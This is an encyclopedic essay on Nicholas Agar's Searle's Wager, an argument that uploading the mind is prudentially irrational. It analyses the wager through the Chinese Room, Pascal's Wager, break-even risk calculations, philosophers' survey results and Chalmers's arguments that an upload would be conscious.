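# Searle's Wager: Nicholas Agar's Argument Against Uploading the Mind

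## What Searle's Wager says

Searle's Wager is an argument against uploading, the transfer of a person's whole psychology from the brain to a computer. The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar devised it and named it after John Searle (1932–2025), the American philosopher who held that no computer can think merely by running a program. If Searle was right, people who upload themselves and give up their brains die, and a machine with no experience of anything carries on under their names. Agar claims only that there is a real chance Searle was right, and that uploading offers too little to justify the risk for somebody who could otherwise go on living well. His claim concerns prudential rationality, which is about what it is rational to do for one's own good, whatever morality may require.

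Agar first set out the argument in *Humanity's End* (2010), where he answers four advocates of radical enhancement: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes. The Wager appears in the two chapters on Kurzweil, which are somewhat separate from the rest of the book. Agar mainly argues in the book that human beings should not gamble on posthuman values, and the philosopher John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011), was disappointed to find so little of that argument in the Kurzweil chapters.

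Agar then restated the Wager as a self-contained paper, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011). That month the philosopher Neil Levy objected in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that people cannot avoid every action that might kill them. Agar replied in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). His chapter in the 2014 collection *Intelligence Unbound* follows his 2011 paper almost heading for heading.

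### Uploading, and Kurzweil's case for it

Agar uses the word "uploading" for two processes. In the first, a fully biological person presses a button and copies her entire psychology into a computer all at once. In the second, electronic chips replace her neurons a few at a time, and uploading is the event at which circuits replace the brain as the main vehicle of her psychology. Any neurons that remain after that are accessories to the electronics. Agar admits that the timing of this event may be vague, and that it may be spread over several operations.

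In a 2014 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher took the Wager to concern only copying. Agar's definition is wider, and Danaher's own summary of the book three years earlier covered both scenarios. The narrower reading has some support, though, because Agar expects people who refuse uploading to still enhance their brains with many electronic parts. He thinks they will willingly replace what he calls peripheral parts of the mind, such as those that process visual information, but will stop short of uploading by keeping the parts responsible for the thinking they consider essential to their conscious experience.

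Kurzweil sees no reason to stop. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he builds on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which the gains from technology grow exponentially. On this view, computers improve exponentially, while brains improve at the pace of biological evolution. Brain signals travel at about 100 metres per second and electronic signals at about 300 million, so Kurzweil concludes that an electronic counterpart of a brain would think thousands to millions of times faster. In *Scientific American*, he adds that someone who has learnt French cannot download it to a friend, because the knowledge consists of intricate patterns of connections and chemical concentrations among brain cells, which nobody can quickly transfer. Machines can transfer what they learn quickly, so he thinks computers that reach human intelligence will "necessarily soar past it".

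If chips can do everything neurons do, and do it better, people will keep replacing their neurons until none are left. After that, their minds will improve as fast as computers do. Kurzweil expects these minds to become millions and then billions of times more intelligent than people are now, and eventually to turn the matter of the universe into an extension of their own thinking.

Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers would match human thought in 2029. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, he kept that date for a machine able to pass as human in conversation, though he thought it would probably come sooner. According to a notice of the book titled *New Book*, he expects people to be able to upload a whole brain by the early 2040s. Nobody faces the choice yet, but Agar thinks it matters now because, if uploading will be a bad bet, artificial intelligence researchers have a reason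 to work on other things.

### Strong AI, weak AI and the Chinese Room

Everything Kurzweil promises depends on the computer containing a conscious person who can enjoy it. Agar uses "strong AI" for the view that a computer could genuinely and consciously think, and "weak AI" for the view that computers can only simulate thought, however well they do it. To believers in weak AI, calling a computer a thinker is like expecting a computer model of a volcano to erupt. If they are right, uploading ends a person's experience, just as a gunshot to the head would. If strong AI is true, uploading may be more like surgery under general anaesthetic, from which the patient wakes with new powers.

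The terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" come from Searle (1980), *Minds, brains, and programs*, who defined them differently. For him, weak AI was the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and he did not object to it. Strong AI was the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind, and that its program explains how human minds work. One can consistently hold both of Searle's views, but Agar's versions exclude each other because he uses them as the two sides of a bet.

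Searle's case against strong AI is the Chinese Room thought experiment. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, including questions whose answers the stories left unstated, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger ate it. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with English rules for matching its symbols to those of the first purely by shape. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call his replies answers and the English rules the program. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody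 outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that Schank's computer does not understand the stories either, since he is doing everything it does.

An obvious objection is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and paper, understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and do the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

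Searle's argument is meant to apply to every program, including ones nobody has written yet, because a person could carry out any program's steps by attending to the shapes of the symbols, without learning what any of them mean. Programs deal with syntax, the form of symbols and the operations on them, and Searle holds that syntax alone never produces semantics, or meaning. In a later summary, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes, he wrote that "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have".

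Uploading would require a program that imitates a brain, and Searle considered that kind of program too. He imagines one that reproduces every firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man in the room runs it by opening and closing valves on water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle finds it absurd to suppose that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, they have the formal pattern of the brain's activity but lack the causal powers by which neurons produce thought.

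This argument is weaker than the original, at the point where Agar most needs a strong one. In the first story, Searle could appeal to his own failure to understand. With the pipes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he relies on an intuition that waterworks do not understand things, but no one has well-tested intuitions about a very large system of waterworks.

Searle wrote that brains are machines and that an artefact with the same causal powers would also think. He considered it an empirical question whether some other material could have those powers, but he denied that running a program is ever enough for thought. If Searle is right, an artificial brain could think because of something other than its program, but thought would not be assured by chips that merely compute what neurons compute. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described what might happen if such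 chips replaced a person's brain cells one by one. The person would go on speaking exactly as before but would at some point stop meaning anything by it.

Agar also applies Searle's 1980 argument to a different question. The Chinese Room is about understanding, whereas people deciding whether to upload will care first about being conscious at all. Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument does not directly support that shift. One could hold that the right program brings understanding without consciousness. This does little harm to Agar's argument, which needs only a live possibility that computers are not conscious, whether or not the Chinese Room is the best reason for taking that possibility seriously.

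Kurzweil replies that Searle's reasoning would also show that brains understand nothing, because they work by shifting concentrations of neurotransmitters, which are in themselves as meaningless as the symbols in the room. He also asks who could say that a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain would not, as a whole, be conscious. But he concedes that objective measurement cannot entirely settle questions about consciousness, which leaves some of the work to philosophy. Agar takes this as an admission that there is room for reasonable disagreement. He doubts that the people who first face the choice to upload will be clever enough to end that disagreement, so they will have to decide while the question is open. Physicists regard Greek physics as a mere curiosity, but philosophers still don't see Greek answers about the mind that way, even after two thousand years and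 with much better instruments than Plato had.

### Pascal's model and Agar's four outcomes

The seventeenth-century French thinker Blaise Pascal had already treated the open question of God's existence as a bet. If God exists, believers gain an eternity in paradise and unbelievers miss it. If God does not exist, believers lose some time to religious observance. The prize is infinite, so any chance of it above zero outweighs every finite loss. Pascal concluded that even people who think God's existence very unlikely should try to make themselves believe, for instance by taking up religious practices. A standard objection is that he left out possibilities, such as a God who punishes belief.

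Agar says he does not endorse Pascal's Wager. He borrows its form, in which a proposition can give people a decisive reason to act even if they think it is probably false. He thinks the objection that Pascal leaves out possibilities does not apply to his own version, because a person either survives uploading or does not. Neither side of Agar's bet carries an infinite prize, which makes his Wager less outlandish than Pascal's but harder to defend, since he cannot ignore how probable Searle's conclusion is.

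His table of outcomes runs as follows.

| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is you, and it is conscious | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to upload | A: You live, with whatever enhancements leave a biological brain intact. You miss greater ones. | B: You live, with the same enhancements. You escape death and replacement by an unconscious machine. |
| Upload and destroy your brain | C: You live, with enhancements open only to electronic minds. Your life is longer, your intellect greater, and you are free of disease. | D: You are dead. A machine incapable of conscious thought has taken your place. |

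One of Agar's section headings treats A as the outcome of uploading and C as the outcome of refusing, which reverses the labels in his table. The 2014 chapter repeats this mistake. Danaher labels the outcomes differently, using *a* and *c* for the outcomes of uploading.

Agar supposes for simplicity that anyone who uploads must consent to the destruction of the biological original. He expects people to agree fairly readily, because a machine super-intelligence would want its former self around about as much as we would want an australopithecine ancestor around. He also opposes copying oneself and keeping the original alive, but for a different reason. He doubts that biological humans could live securely beside minds that kept growing more powerful.

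The table is also less complete than Agar suggests. Its first column covers an upload that is both conscious and you, while the second covers one that is not conscious. The table has no column for a conscious upload that is somebody else, a new person with your memories. That outcome would also be death for the person who uploaded, so the omission, if anything, understates the risk.

### The argument in steps

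Agar does not number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. Anyone offered uploading must either upload or refuse.
2. There is a real chance that the upload would not be conscious, and in that case uploading is death.
3. Refusing leaves a good life whether Kurzweil is right (A) or Searle is (B).
4. Death (D) would be a very great loss to the people who face the choice.
5. Surviving as an upload (C) is not much better than refusing (A), and may be worse.
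6. So it is prudentially irrational to upload.

In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher gives a more formal version that compares expected utilities. This means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each choice, and taking the choice with the higher total. He noticed at once that there are no figures to put in, so the argument relies on premises 2 to 5 instead. It needs them together because a real chance of death does not make a choice irrational if the person has little to lose or a great deal to gain.

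Premises 3 and 4 are partly forecasts. Agar expects medicine to have lengthened healthy life enormously before anyone can upload, so people who refuse will give up very little security, and those whom uploading kills will lose centuries. He is not thinking of people alive today, for whom uploading might be a last hope. Premise 5 is a claim about value. Agar argues that the lesser enhancements will already give people most of what they want, and that the greater ones might stop them caring about their own children.

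Premise 2 draws on Searle, but Agar relies on him surprisingly little. Agar suspects that a poll of philosophers of mind would show some hostility to the Chinese Room. He is also a committed physicalist, as Danaher notes in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), and he thinks that physicalism, if true, makes strong AI more probable. Even so, he argues that people can be confident enough of strong AI to defend it vigorously in a seminar and still be irrational to stake their lives on it.

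## How much risk of death makes uploading irrational

People who are fairly sure that computers can be conscious still have to decide how much doubt would make uploading irrational. Pascal's readers didn't need to set such a limit, because the prize in his wager is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the calculation. If p is the probability that God exists, the expected utility of believing in God is p times infinity plus a finite amount. This is infinite for any p above zero, while the expected utility of not believing is finite. On this calculation, somebody who gives God one chance in a billion should bet the same way as somebody who gives him one chance in two.

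The infinite reward also creates a problem for Pascal's argument. If you toss a coin and try to believe only if it lands heads, your expected utility is the same as if you simply try to believe, because half of infinity is still infinity. The same is true if you try to believe only if a one-in-a-million lottery ticket wins. The philosophers Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that Pascal's premises therefore don't favor belief over other choices, since nearly anything you do may leave some chance that you will end up a believer.

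Agar's argument depends on the stakes being finite, so that the size of the risk matters. If biological life and uploaded life were both infinitely good, even a 1% chance of surviving the upload would have infinite expected utility, and refusing would be no better than uploading.

### Levy's objection and Agar's concession

In *Humanity's End*, Agar wrote as if the size of the risk did not matter. He said that if there is room for rational disagreement, people should not treat the probability that Searle is correct as zero, and added, "This is all that the Wager requires". Levy therefore reads Agar as relying on the principle that people should avoid any action that might kill them, and objects that this principle is "not action guiding" because it covers far too many actions.

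Danaher, writing for the IEET, lays out the objection as a reduction to absurdity. Agar's argument requires people to avoid every action that carries any chance of death. That would rule out many actions, including crossing the road and some that Agar himself accepts. Ruling out all of these would be absurd, so the principle is absurd.

Neural implants are an awkward case for Agar. He accepts them in peripheral parts of the brain because he assumes the brain is modular, so that surgeons can replace one part without disturbing the parts that matter for consciousness. As Danaher reports, Levy replies that this assumption might be false and that replacing single parts might also end consciousness, in which case the implants Agar recommends would kill people. The chance of this may be small, but it is not zero, and Levy says the same about genetic modification.

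He also points out that Agar's argument depends on other disputed claims, including why death is bad and what it takes for a person to cease to exist, which might also be false. If bare possibilities were decisive, the possibility that death is not bad would count in favour of uploading, and the principle would give us no way to choose between the conflicting possibilities.

People who followed the principle strictly could neither upload nor refuse to, because those who keep their biological brains can still die in accidents.

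A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that if Agar may introduce a risk that uploading undetectably destroys the mind, his opponents may introduce a risk that minds will undetectably vanish unless people upload. Another commenter asked whether the two possibilities were equally likely. They surely aren't, since Searle gave arguments for his view and nobody has given any for the alternative. But this answer depends on comparing probabilities, so it is inconsistent with the idea that any probability above zero is enough to make uploading irrational.

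None of this shows that uploading would be rational, and according to the IEET, Levy takes no position on whether it would be. It is also unclear whether Agar ever held the principle. Danaher had read the book before he saw Levy's critique, and had assumed that Agar objected only to risks above some threshold, or to uploading being much riskier than refusing.

The 2011 paper gives that reading some support. It repeats the sentence that Levy attacks, but in the next section Agar says that even a very large finite benefit from refusing to upload may give only a small expected return if Searle's conclusion has a tiny probability.

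According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Agar's 2012 reply explicitly concedes to Levy that a non-zero risk of death is not enough by itself to make uploading irrational, and that the risk must cross some threshold of reasonableness. Agar gives no figure for the threshold, but he argues from epistemic modesty that the risk of uploading is high enough to cross it.

The risk of death a person can rationally accept depends on the benefit, so no single figure applies to every choice. A patient might sensibly accept a 5% chance of dying in an operation to end constant pain, but would be foolish to accept the same chance to have a wart removed.

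### The break-even risk

Danaher's expected-utility version of the Wager makes it possible to work out the threshold for uploading. In the letters of Agar's table, with q for the probability that uploading is death, the two choices come to:

Uploading: (1 − q) × C + q × D

Refusing: (1 − q) × A + q × B

Outcomes A and B can share a value, L, because in both you go on living as an enhanced biological human being. Refusing is then worth L whether Searle or Kurzweil is right, and it is the better choice when:

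L > (1 − q) × C + q × D

This is the same as:

q × (L − D) > (1 − q) × (C − L)

On the left is the chance of death multiplied by what death would take away. On the right is the chance of survival multiplied by what a surviving upload would gain over somebody who refused. Solving for q, and assuming that surviving as an upload is better than being dead, gives the break-even condition:

q > (C − L) / (C − D)

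People should upload if the risk is lower than this fraction and refuse if it is higher. The risk q must include every way uploading could result in death, including the outcome missing from Agar's table, in which the upload is conscious but is someone else. L must allow for the accidents and diseases that might shorten a biological life.

Setting the value of death at zero lets L and C measure the worth of the life still ahead. This does not affect the threshold, which depends only on differences between values. Uploading then has the higher expected value only if C is greater than L / (1 − q).

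| Chance that uploading is death (q) | Uploading pays only if C is more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01L |
| 5% | 1.05L |
| 20% | 1.25L |
| 50% | 2L |
| 90% | 10L |

Agar gives the example of a person who thinks there is an 80% probability that computers can think. He argues that the remaining 20%, or even less, makes uploading irrational. At 20%, he is right only if life as an upload would be worth less than 1.25 times the life the person would have by refusing. At 5%, it would have to be worth less than about 1.05 times as much. So even a fairly high probability that Searle is right does not settle whether uploading is irrational without a claim about how good life as an upload would be.

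Kurzweil's admirers will not readily accept that claim. On this calculation, someone who thinks life as an upload would be a hundred times as good as the alternative should upload at any risk of death below 99%. The comparison with Pascal works against Agar here, because the enormous prize in Pascal's Wager goes to people who follow Pascal's advice, whereas any enormous prize from uploading would go to people who ignore Agar's.

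A finite prize can have the same effect. Hájek and Jackson retell a story by Bostrom, known as Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will keep his word. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet. An advocate of uploading could likewise answer every increase in the estimated risk with a bigger promise, unless there is a limit to how much better an uploaded life can be for the person choosing it.

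One way to resist the mugger is to ignore very small probabilities. The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith holds that for any decision, a fully rational person need not consider outcomes below some threshold of probability. This would help Agar little, because a 1% chance of surviving an upload is far too large to ignore on most views, and people who are extremely confident in strong AI could use the same principle to dismiss Searle. The principle also faces an objection, cited by Hájek and Jackson, that people who discount small probabilities will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

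### Whether Agar's two claims are enough

Without real figures, Agar has to rely on two claims about value. The first is that death is "much worse" than living, and the second is that uploading and surviving is "not much better, and possibly worse" than refusing, in the wording of Philosophical Disquisitions. Danaher confirmed that these claims supported Agar's conclusion for a certain range of values. He could not prove this for all values and probabilities, and invited readers to try.

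A small risk of death does not necessarily make uploading irrational, even if death is much worse than refusing and surviving as an upload is only a little better. Suppose refusing is worth 100, surviving as an upload 110 and death 0. If there is a 5% chance that uploading is death, its expected utility is 0.95 × 110, or 104.5, which is higher than the 100 for refusing. In this example, uploading becomes the worse bet only when the chance of death exceeds 10/110, or about 9%.

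The claim fails for any numbers that make C even slightly greater than L, because the break-even risk is then above zero and uploading comes out ahead at any risk below it. The two claims do lower the threshold. If surviving as an upload adds little and death takes away a lot, only a small risk is worth taking. How small depends on numbers that "much worse" and "not much better" don't specify.

A LessWrong post about Agar's paper reached a similar conclusion without the algebra. Its writer accepted that uploading carries a small philosophical risk, in addition to the practical risk that the procedure fails. Uploading is therefore not better than life extension in every possible case, which the writer thought uncontroversial. But these risks alone do not make uploading irrational, just as surgery is not irrational merely because some patients die.

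The formula also shows that making death a greater loss strengthens the Wager only if the advantage of uploading does not grow in proportion. Suppose the long lives that Agar expects from medicine raise the value of refusing from 100 to 1,000. If the value of life as an upload also rises tenfold, from 110 to 1,100, the threshold stays at about 9%. If uploading still adds only 10, so that C is 1,010, the threshold falls to about 1%.

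Hájek and Jackson describe a way to make Pascal's Wager work with a finite reward, which might let Agar make his own Wager work for everyone without an infinite penalty for death. An argument for belief in God has to persuade only the people it actually addresses, rather than people with every conceivable probability. Because the argument addresses finitely many people, one of them must assign God's existence the lowest probability above zero. A finite reward large enough to persuade that person will also persuade everyone else whose probability is above zero.

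Agar could try the same thing. Suppose the most confident believers in strong AI allow one chance in a thousand that uploading is death. The Wager gives them reason to refuse only if life as an upload is worth less than about 1.001 times the life they would otherwise have. Pascal could raise the prize for a sceptic because he was offering heaven. Agar would instead have to strengthen his claim that uploading is not much better, and show that one of the largest changes anyone could make to their life would improve it by less than about a thousandth.

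### When any risk is too much

But Agar's second claim also includes the possibility that surviving as an upload is worse than refusing. If it is no better, the Wager becomes a different and much stronger argument.

Pascal gives an argument of this kind before he brings in infinity. He says that those who bet on God gain everything if they are right and lose nothing if they are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the relation between the two bets superdominance. One choice superdominates another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best outcome, and it is strictly better in at least one possible case. People can then choose between them without knowing how probable each case is.

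Now suppose that life as an upload is worth as much as life as an enhanced biological human. People who refuse get L whether Kurzweil or Searle is right, while people who upload get L if Kurzweil is right and die if Searle is right. Uploading can never leave them better off and might kill them, so any chance of death makes it irrational. In the break-even formula, C − L is zero, so the threshold is also zero.

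Levy's objection fails against this argument, which rules out risking death only when there is nothing to gain. People who cross the road usually want something on the other side, and people who accept a neural implant expect it to improve their lives. The sentence that Levy attacked is also true of this version, which needs only a probability above zero that Searle is right.

Agar's Wager is two arguments. If uploading would make life better, he has to show that the risk of death is above the break-even point. If it would not, he doesn't have to estimate the risk, but he has to defend the bolder claim that uploaded life would be no better. The phrase "not much better, and possibly worse" covers both cases, which may be why Agar says in one place that a non-zero probability is all he needs and in another that a tiny one may be too little.

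The second argument has the same weakness as Pascal's. Pascal imagines an opponent who replies, "I may perhaps wager too much", meaning that people lose something by living a life of religious observance if there is no God. If they lose anything, betting on God no longer superdominates, and Pascal has to bring in probabilities. Agar has to bring them in too if uploading leaves those who survive it even slightly better off overall.

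If life as an upload would be strictly worse than refusing, people should refuse even if they are certain that Kurzweil is right about consciousness. The risk of death would give them another reason to refuse, but they would not need it. Searle's doubts therefore change the decision only if surviving as an upload would be at least as good as refusing.

Most people facing the choice would probably not know whether life as an upload would be better or worse. Even the possibility that it would be worse reduces the risk of death they should accept. Suppose someone values refusing at 100 and thinks a surviving upload's life is equally likely to be worth 120 or 80. Refusing does not superdominate, because uploading might bring 120. But the average is 100, the same as refusing, so the break-even risk is again zero. If she instead thinks there is a 60% chance of 120 and a 40% chance of 80, the average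 rises to 104 and she should accept a risk of death of up to about 4%.

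## How likely it is that uploading would be death

Anyone who thinks uploading might improve their life has to estimate how likely it is to kill them. Agar argues that this risk can't be negligible, even for people with good arguments for strong AI, because others who have thought just as hard about the question disagree with them. He offers no way to calculate the risk.

### Epistemic modesty and the omniscient being

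Agar calls the principle behind this argument epistemic modesty. In *Is mind-uploading existentially risky? (Part Three)* (2014), Danaher takes its wording from Agar's reply to Levy. Under this principle, you should take seriously the possibility that other people are right when they disagree with you about a matter of fact, their access to it seems as good as yours, and they seem to have no ulterior motive for their view. The condition about motives lets Agar dismiss Holocaust deniers, and tobacco companies that claim smoking has health benefits, without dismissing Searle.

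Agar also thinks philosophers should be cautious because of how they work. They compare the reasons for rival views, endorse the view whose reasons seem stronger, and then present it as the conclusion of a valid argument, which can hide how close the comparison was. Today's calculators and phones compute without any intelligence. Searle expects the same of future computers, while Kurzweil expects more power and better programs to make them intelligent, and Agar considers neither expectation absurd. Someone who weighs all this might well end up 80% confident in strong AI and 20% doubtful, as in Agar's example.

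The principle also applies to Searle's supporters, who should take seriously the possibility that an upload would be conscious. It gives confident people on both sides a reason to move towards the middle, but it doesn't determine how far they should move. A believer in strong AI could follow it and allow either a 2% or a 20% chance of being wrong. If uploading would make life 10% better, a 2% risk of death is worth taking but a 20% risk is not.

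Agar also doubts strong AI because the theories that bear on it are uncertain, and even physicalism, which he accepts, might be false. Suppose someone is 90% confident in physicalism, and gives strong AI an 85% chance if physicalism is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Her credence in strong AI is then 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 0.8. Danaher accepts this kind of reasoning, but warns that combining enough uncertain propositions can make almost anything look improbable. One safeguard is to include the chance that strong AI is true even if physicalism is false. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes himself as a property dualist, who thinks consciousness involves fundamental properties beyond the physical ones, but he still argues that uploads would be conscious.

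To show what it means to take opponents seriously, Agar imagines an omniscient being who offers you a bet on your core philosophical commitments, such as physicalism, consequentialism and scientific realism. You win a little money if they are true and die if they are false. Agar is pretty sure that physicalism is true but wouldn't bet his life on it, and he recommends the same caution about other controversial doctrines.

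Danaher objects that this bet only restates Searle's Wager in a more general form, and so adds no support for it. He seems to be right. The story illustrates the difference between believing a theory and staking your life on it, but it shows little about how much doubt is reasonable, because the prize is so small that almost any doubt is a reason to refuse. If the money would make the rest of your life a thousandth better, you should refuse once the chance that the theory is wrong exceeds about 0.1%. Agar's refusal to bet on physicalism is therefore consistent with being 99% sure of it.

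### What philosophers believe

Agar expected some hostility to Searle among philosophers of mind because he thought a "dominant ideology" among them was that computation can fully capture the workings of the brain.

David Bourget and Chalmers polled philosophers in 2020. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 67% of the 1,031 who answered the question about the Chinese Room accepted or leaned towards the view that it doesn't understand, and 18% that it does. These were philosophers in general, but a forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, gives separate figures for specialists in a narrower group of leading departments.

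| Accept or lean towards | All respondents | Philosophers of mind | Philosophers of cognitive science |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese Room doesn't understand | 67% | 70% | 50% |
| The Chinese Room understands | 18% | 15% | 34% |
| Some future AI systems are conscious | 39% | 43% | 50% |
| Uploading is death | 54% | 52% | 51% |
| Uploading is survival | 27% | 34% | 35% |

Agar underestimated how many philosophers of mind would agree with Searle about the room. But the survey's specialist samples included only about 90 philosophers of mind and about 40 philosophers of cognitive science. Philosophers can also agree with Searle about the room without ruling out that a program could produce a mind. The most popular theory of consciousness among the philosophers of mind was functionalism, which 38% favoured. It holds that mental states depend on causal organisation, whatever the material.

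Most respondents deny that the room understands, yet only 27% reject consciousness in future AI systems, and 54% call uploading death. These answers can be consistent, because the questions are about different things. Someone can deny that a man with a rule book understands Chinese and still expect some other machine to be conscious. The question about AI is only whether some future systems will be conscious, and it doesn't specify how they will work. Even Searle could have said yes, since he allowed that an artefact with the brain's causal powers would think. The uploading question is about survival, which requires the upload to be conscious and also to be the same person.

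Doubts about whether the upload would be the same person probably explain much of the pessimism. Respondents who rejected consciousness in future AI systems could make up at most about half of those who called uploading death. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds people out of new matter. On that question, 40% of respondents chose death and 35% chose survival, although the rebuilt person would have an ordinary living brain.

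These percentages count the people on each side but don't measure how sure those people are. Suppose the 54% who call uploading death give death a credence of 0.55, the 27% who call it survival give death 0.02, and everyone else gives it 0.5. The average credence in death is then about 0.4. If instead the first group gives death 0.95 and the second gives it 0.45, the average is about 0.73. People deciding whether to upload would also have to judge how much weight to give philosophers' opinions on a question that philosophers haven't settled. Still, anyone who accepts epistemic modesty would find it hard to put the risk at one in a thousand given these answers.

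### Chalmers's argument that an upload would be conscious

Opinion polls matter less if there is a good argument that uploads would be conscious, and Chalmers offers one. He rejects the biological view, which holds that only biological systems can be conscious. He says that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness or how silicon could, and that we know of no difference in principle that would favour neurons.

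He then imagines gradually replacing each neuron in a brain with a computational element that perfectly reproduces its inputs and outputs. The rest of the brain works as before, so the person behaves exactly as she would have otherwise. If she said at the start that she was conscious, she still says so when no neurons are left.

If her consciousness vanished suddenly when surgeons replaced one component, they could have replaced that component in ten smaller steps instead. Her consciousness would then either fade over those steps or vanish at one of them, and the surgeons could divide that step again. If they kept dividing, either her consciousness would fade gradually or all of it would depend on a single neuron or something even smaller. Chalmers thinks the second possibility is extremely unlikely.

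If her consciousness fades, at some stage she will have lost some of her experience. She might see only in black and white, but still describe colours as usual and believe that nothing has changed. She would be conscious but deeply out of touch with her own consciousness. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that she most probably stays fully conscious throughout, and that the finished upload is conscious.

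A similar argument applies to Pylyshyn's patient, who goes on talking but stops meaning anything by it. He must lose the meaning either suddenly or gradually, and anyone who agrees with Searle has to accept one of these unattractive options.

However, the argument covers only perfect functional duplicates. Chalmers assumes that a computer can reproduce everything that neurons and their parts contribute, and real uploads might fall short of this. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum considers a popular plan to copy brains using the connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. This map might leave out neurochemical details that matter. Mandelbaum argues that whether the map is enough depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and he counts a biological theory among the three major ones. Even a convinced functionalist should therefore allow for the risk that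 a copy leaves out something essential.

### Why Agar doubts that a test would settle it

Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. Agar thinks uploads may well convince people that they are conscious, but he doubts that this would show that they are.

Agar imagines that neuroscientists temporarily replace all the parts of your brain that do arithmetic with an implant that calculates in a similar way. They ask you to multiply 5 by 5 and say whether it feels any different. You might notice nothing even if Searle is right, because multiplication may have no distinctive feeling. You would be aware of arriving at 25 and getting ready to say it whether neurons or the implant supplied the answer. If you instead started with 5 and added four more 5s, you would become aware of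 10, 15 and 20 on the way, but the implant might still be calculating without thought and sending these results to the conscious part of your mind.

Replacing more of the brain might only make the loss harder to detect. Agar compares the loss to Alzheimer's disease, in which people tend to discover what they have lost when they fail at something they used to do easily. Someone with good implants would never fail in this way. She would be like a patient whose electronic assistant tells her the names she has forgotten, except that she might not know the assistant was there.

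Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a patient's consciousness could fade gradually without her noticing. Agar's comparison with Alzheimer's makes this somewhat easier to believe, because people with the disease do lose mental powers without noticing. But Alzheimer's can also damage the abilities they would need to notice the loss. Chalmers's patient reasons and remembers as well as ever, and would still have to be badly wrong about what she is experiencing at that moment.

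Another test would be to ask the uploads whether they are conscious. Kurzweil expects them to be convincing, to make people laugh and cry, and to get angry with anyone who doubts them. Agar replies that Searle would expect the same, since the man in the room gives perfect answers in Chinese without understanding them. An upload could also claim to be conscious without lying. If someone doubts that you are conscious, you examine your own mind and insist that you are. Your upload would run the machine equivalent of that process and insist just as firmly, but if Searle is right, it would do so without experiencing anything.

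According to Danaher, Agar's later reply adds that people who upload could at best verify strong AI for themselves, and only after taking the risk. They could not pass on what they had learnt, because an unconscious machine would give the same report.

Agar also wonders whether speed could destroy consciousness. The brain works out the path of a tennis ball and keeps the body balanced without our awareness, and it does both much faster than conscious thought. If consciousness has a speed limit, an upload that thinks a million times faster than we do might exceed it, and slowing the upload down would remove much of the motive for uploading. Agar admits this is speculation, but Chalmers's argument doesn't directly rule it out, because his artificial neurons have to match the speed of the living ones around them.

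### A conscious upload that is somebody else

An upload could be conscious without being you, and Agar's table leaves out this outcome. Chalmers illustrates this with a twin who matches you molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kind of conscious experience as you, but if someone kills you and spares the twin, you still die.

This adds to the risk. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the upload is conscious and a 0.7 chance that a conscious upload is you. Your chance of surviving is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, and the chance of death rises from 0.2 to 0.44. By the break-even formula, uploading would have to offer a life worth about 1.8 times the one you would have by refusing, instead of 1.25 times.

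Chalmers gives an argument on each side. In the pessimistic one, Dave uploads without destroying his brain, which leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the brain exists, it is hard to see why destroying the brain would turn him into Dave. One reply is that people survive as their closest continuer, which DigiDave becomes once BioDave is gone. But this makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to someone else. Chalmers thinks optimists do better to follow the philosopher Derek Parfit and say that Dave splits in two and survives as both, although he is identical to neither.

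In the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one of these operations kills him, and if none does, he is still there at the end. The surgeons could also replace his brain over hours, minutes or seconds, and it isn't obvious why replacing everything at once would be different. Pessimists can answer that the intermediate stages matter. A ship stays the same ship if its crew replaces the planks one at a time, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship.

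Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, which he considers the safest kind. Agar ignores this difference by using a single table for both instant copying and gradual replacement. Someone could reasonably refuse instant copying but accept gradual replacement.

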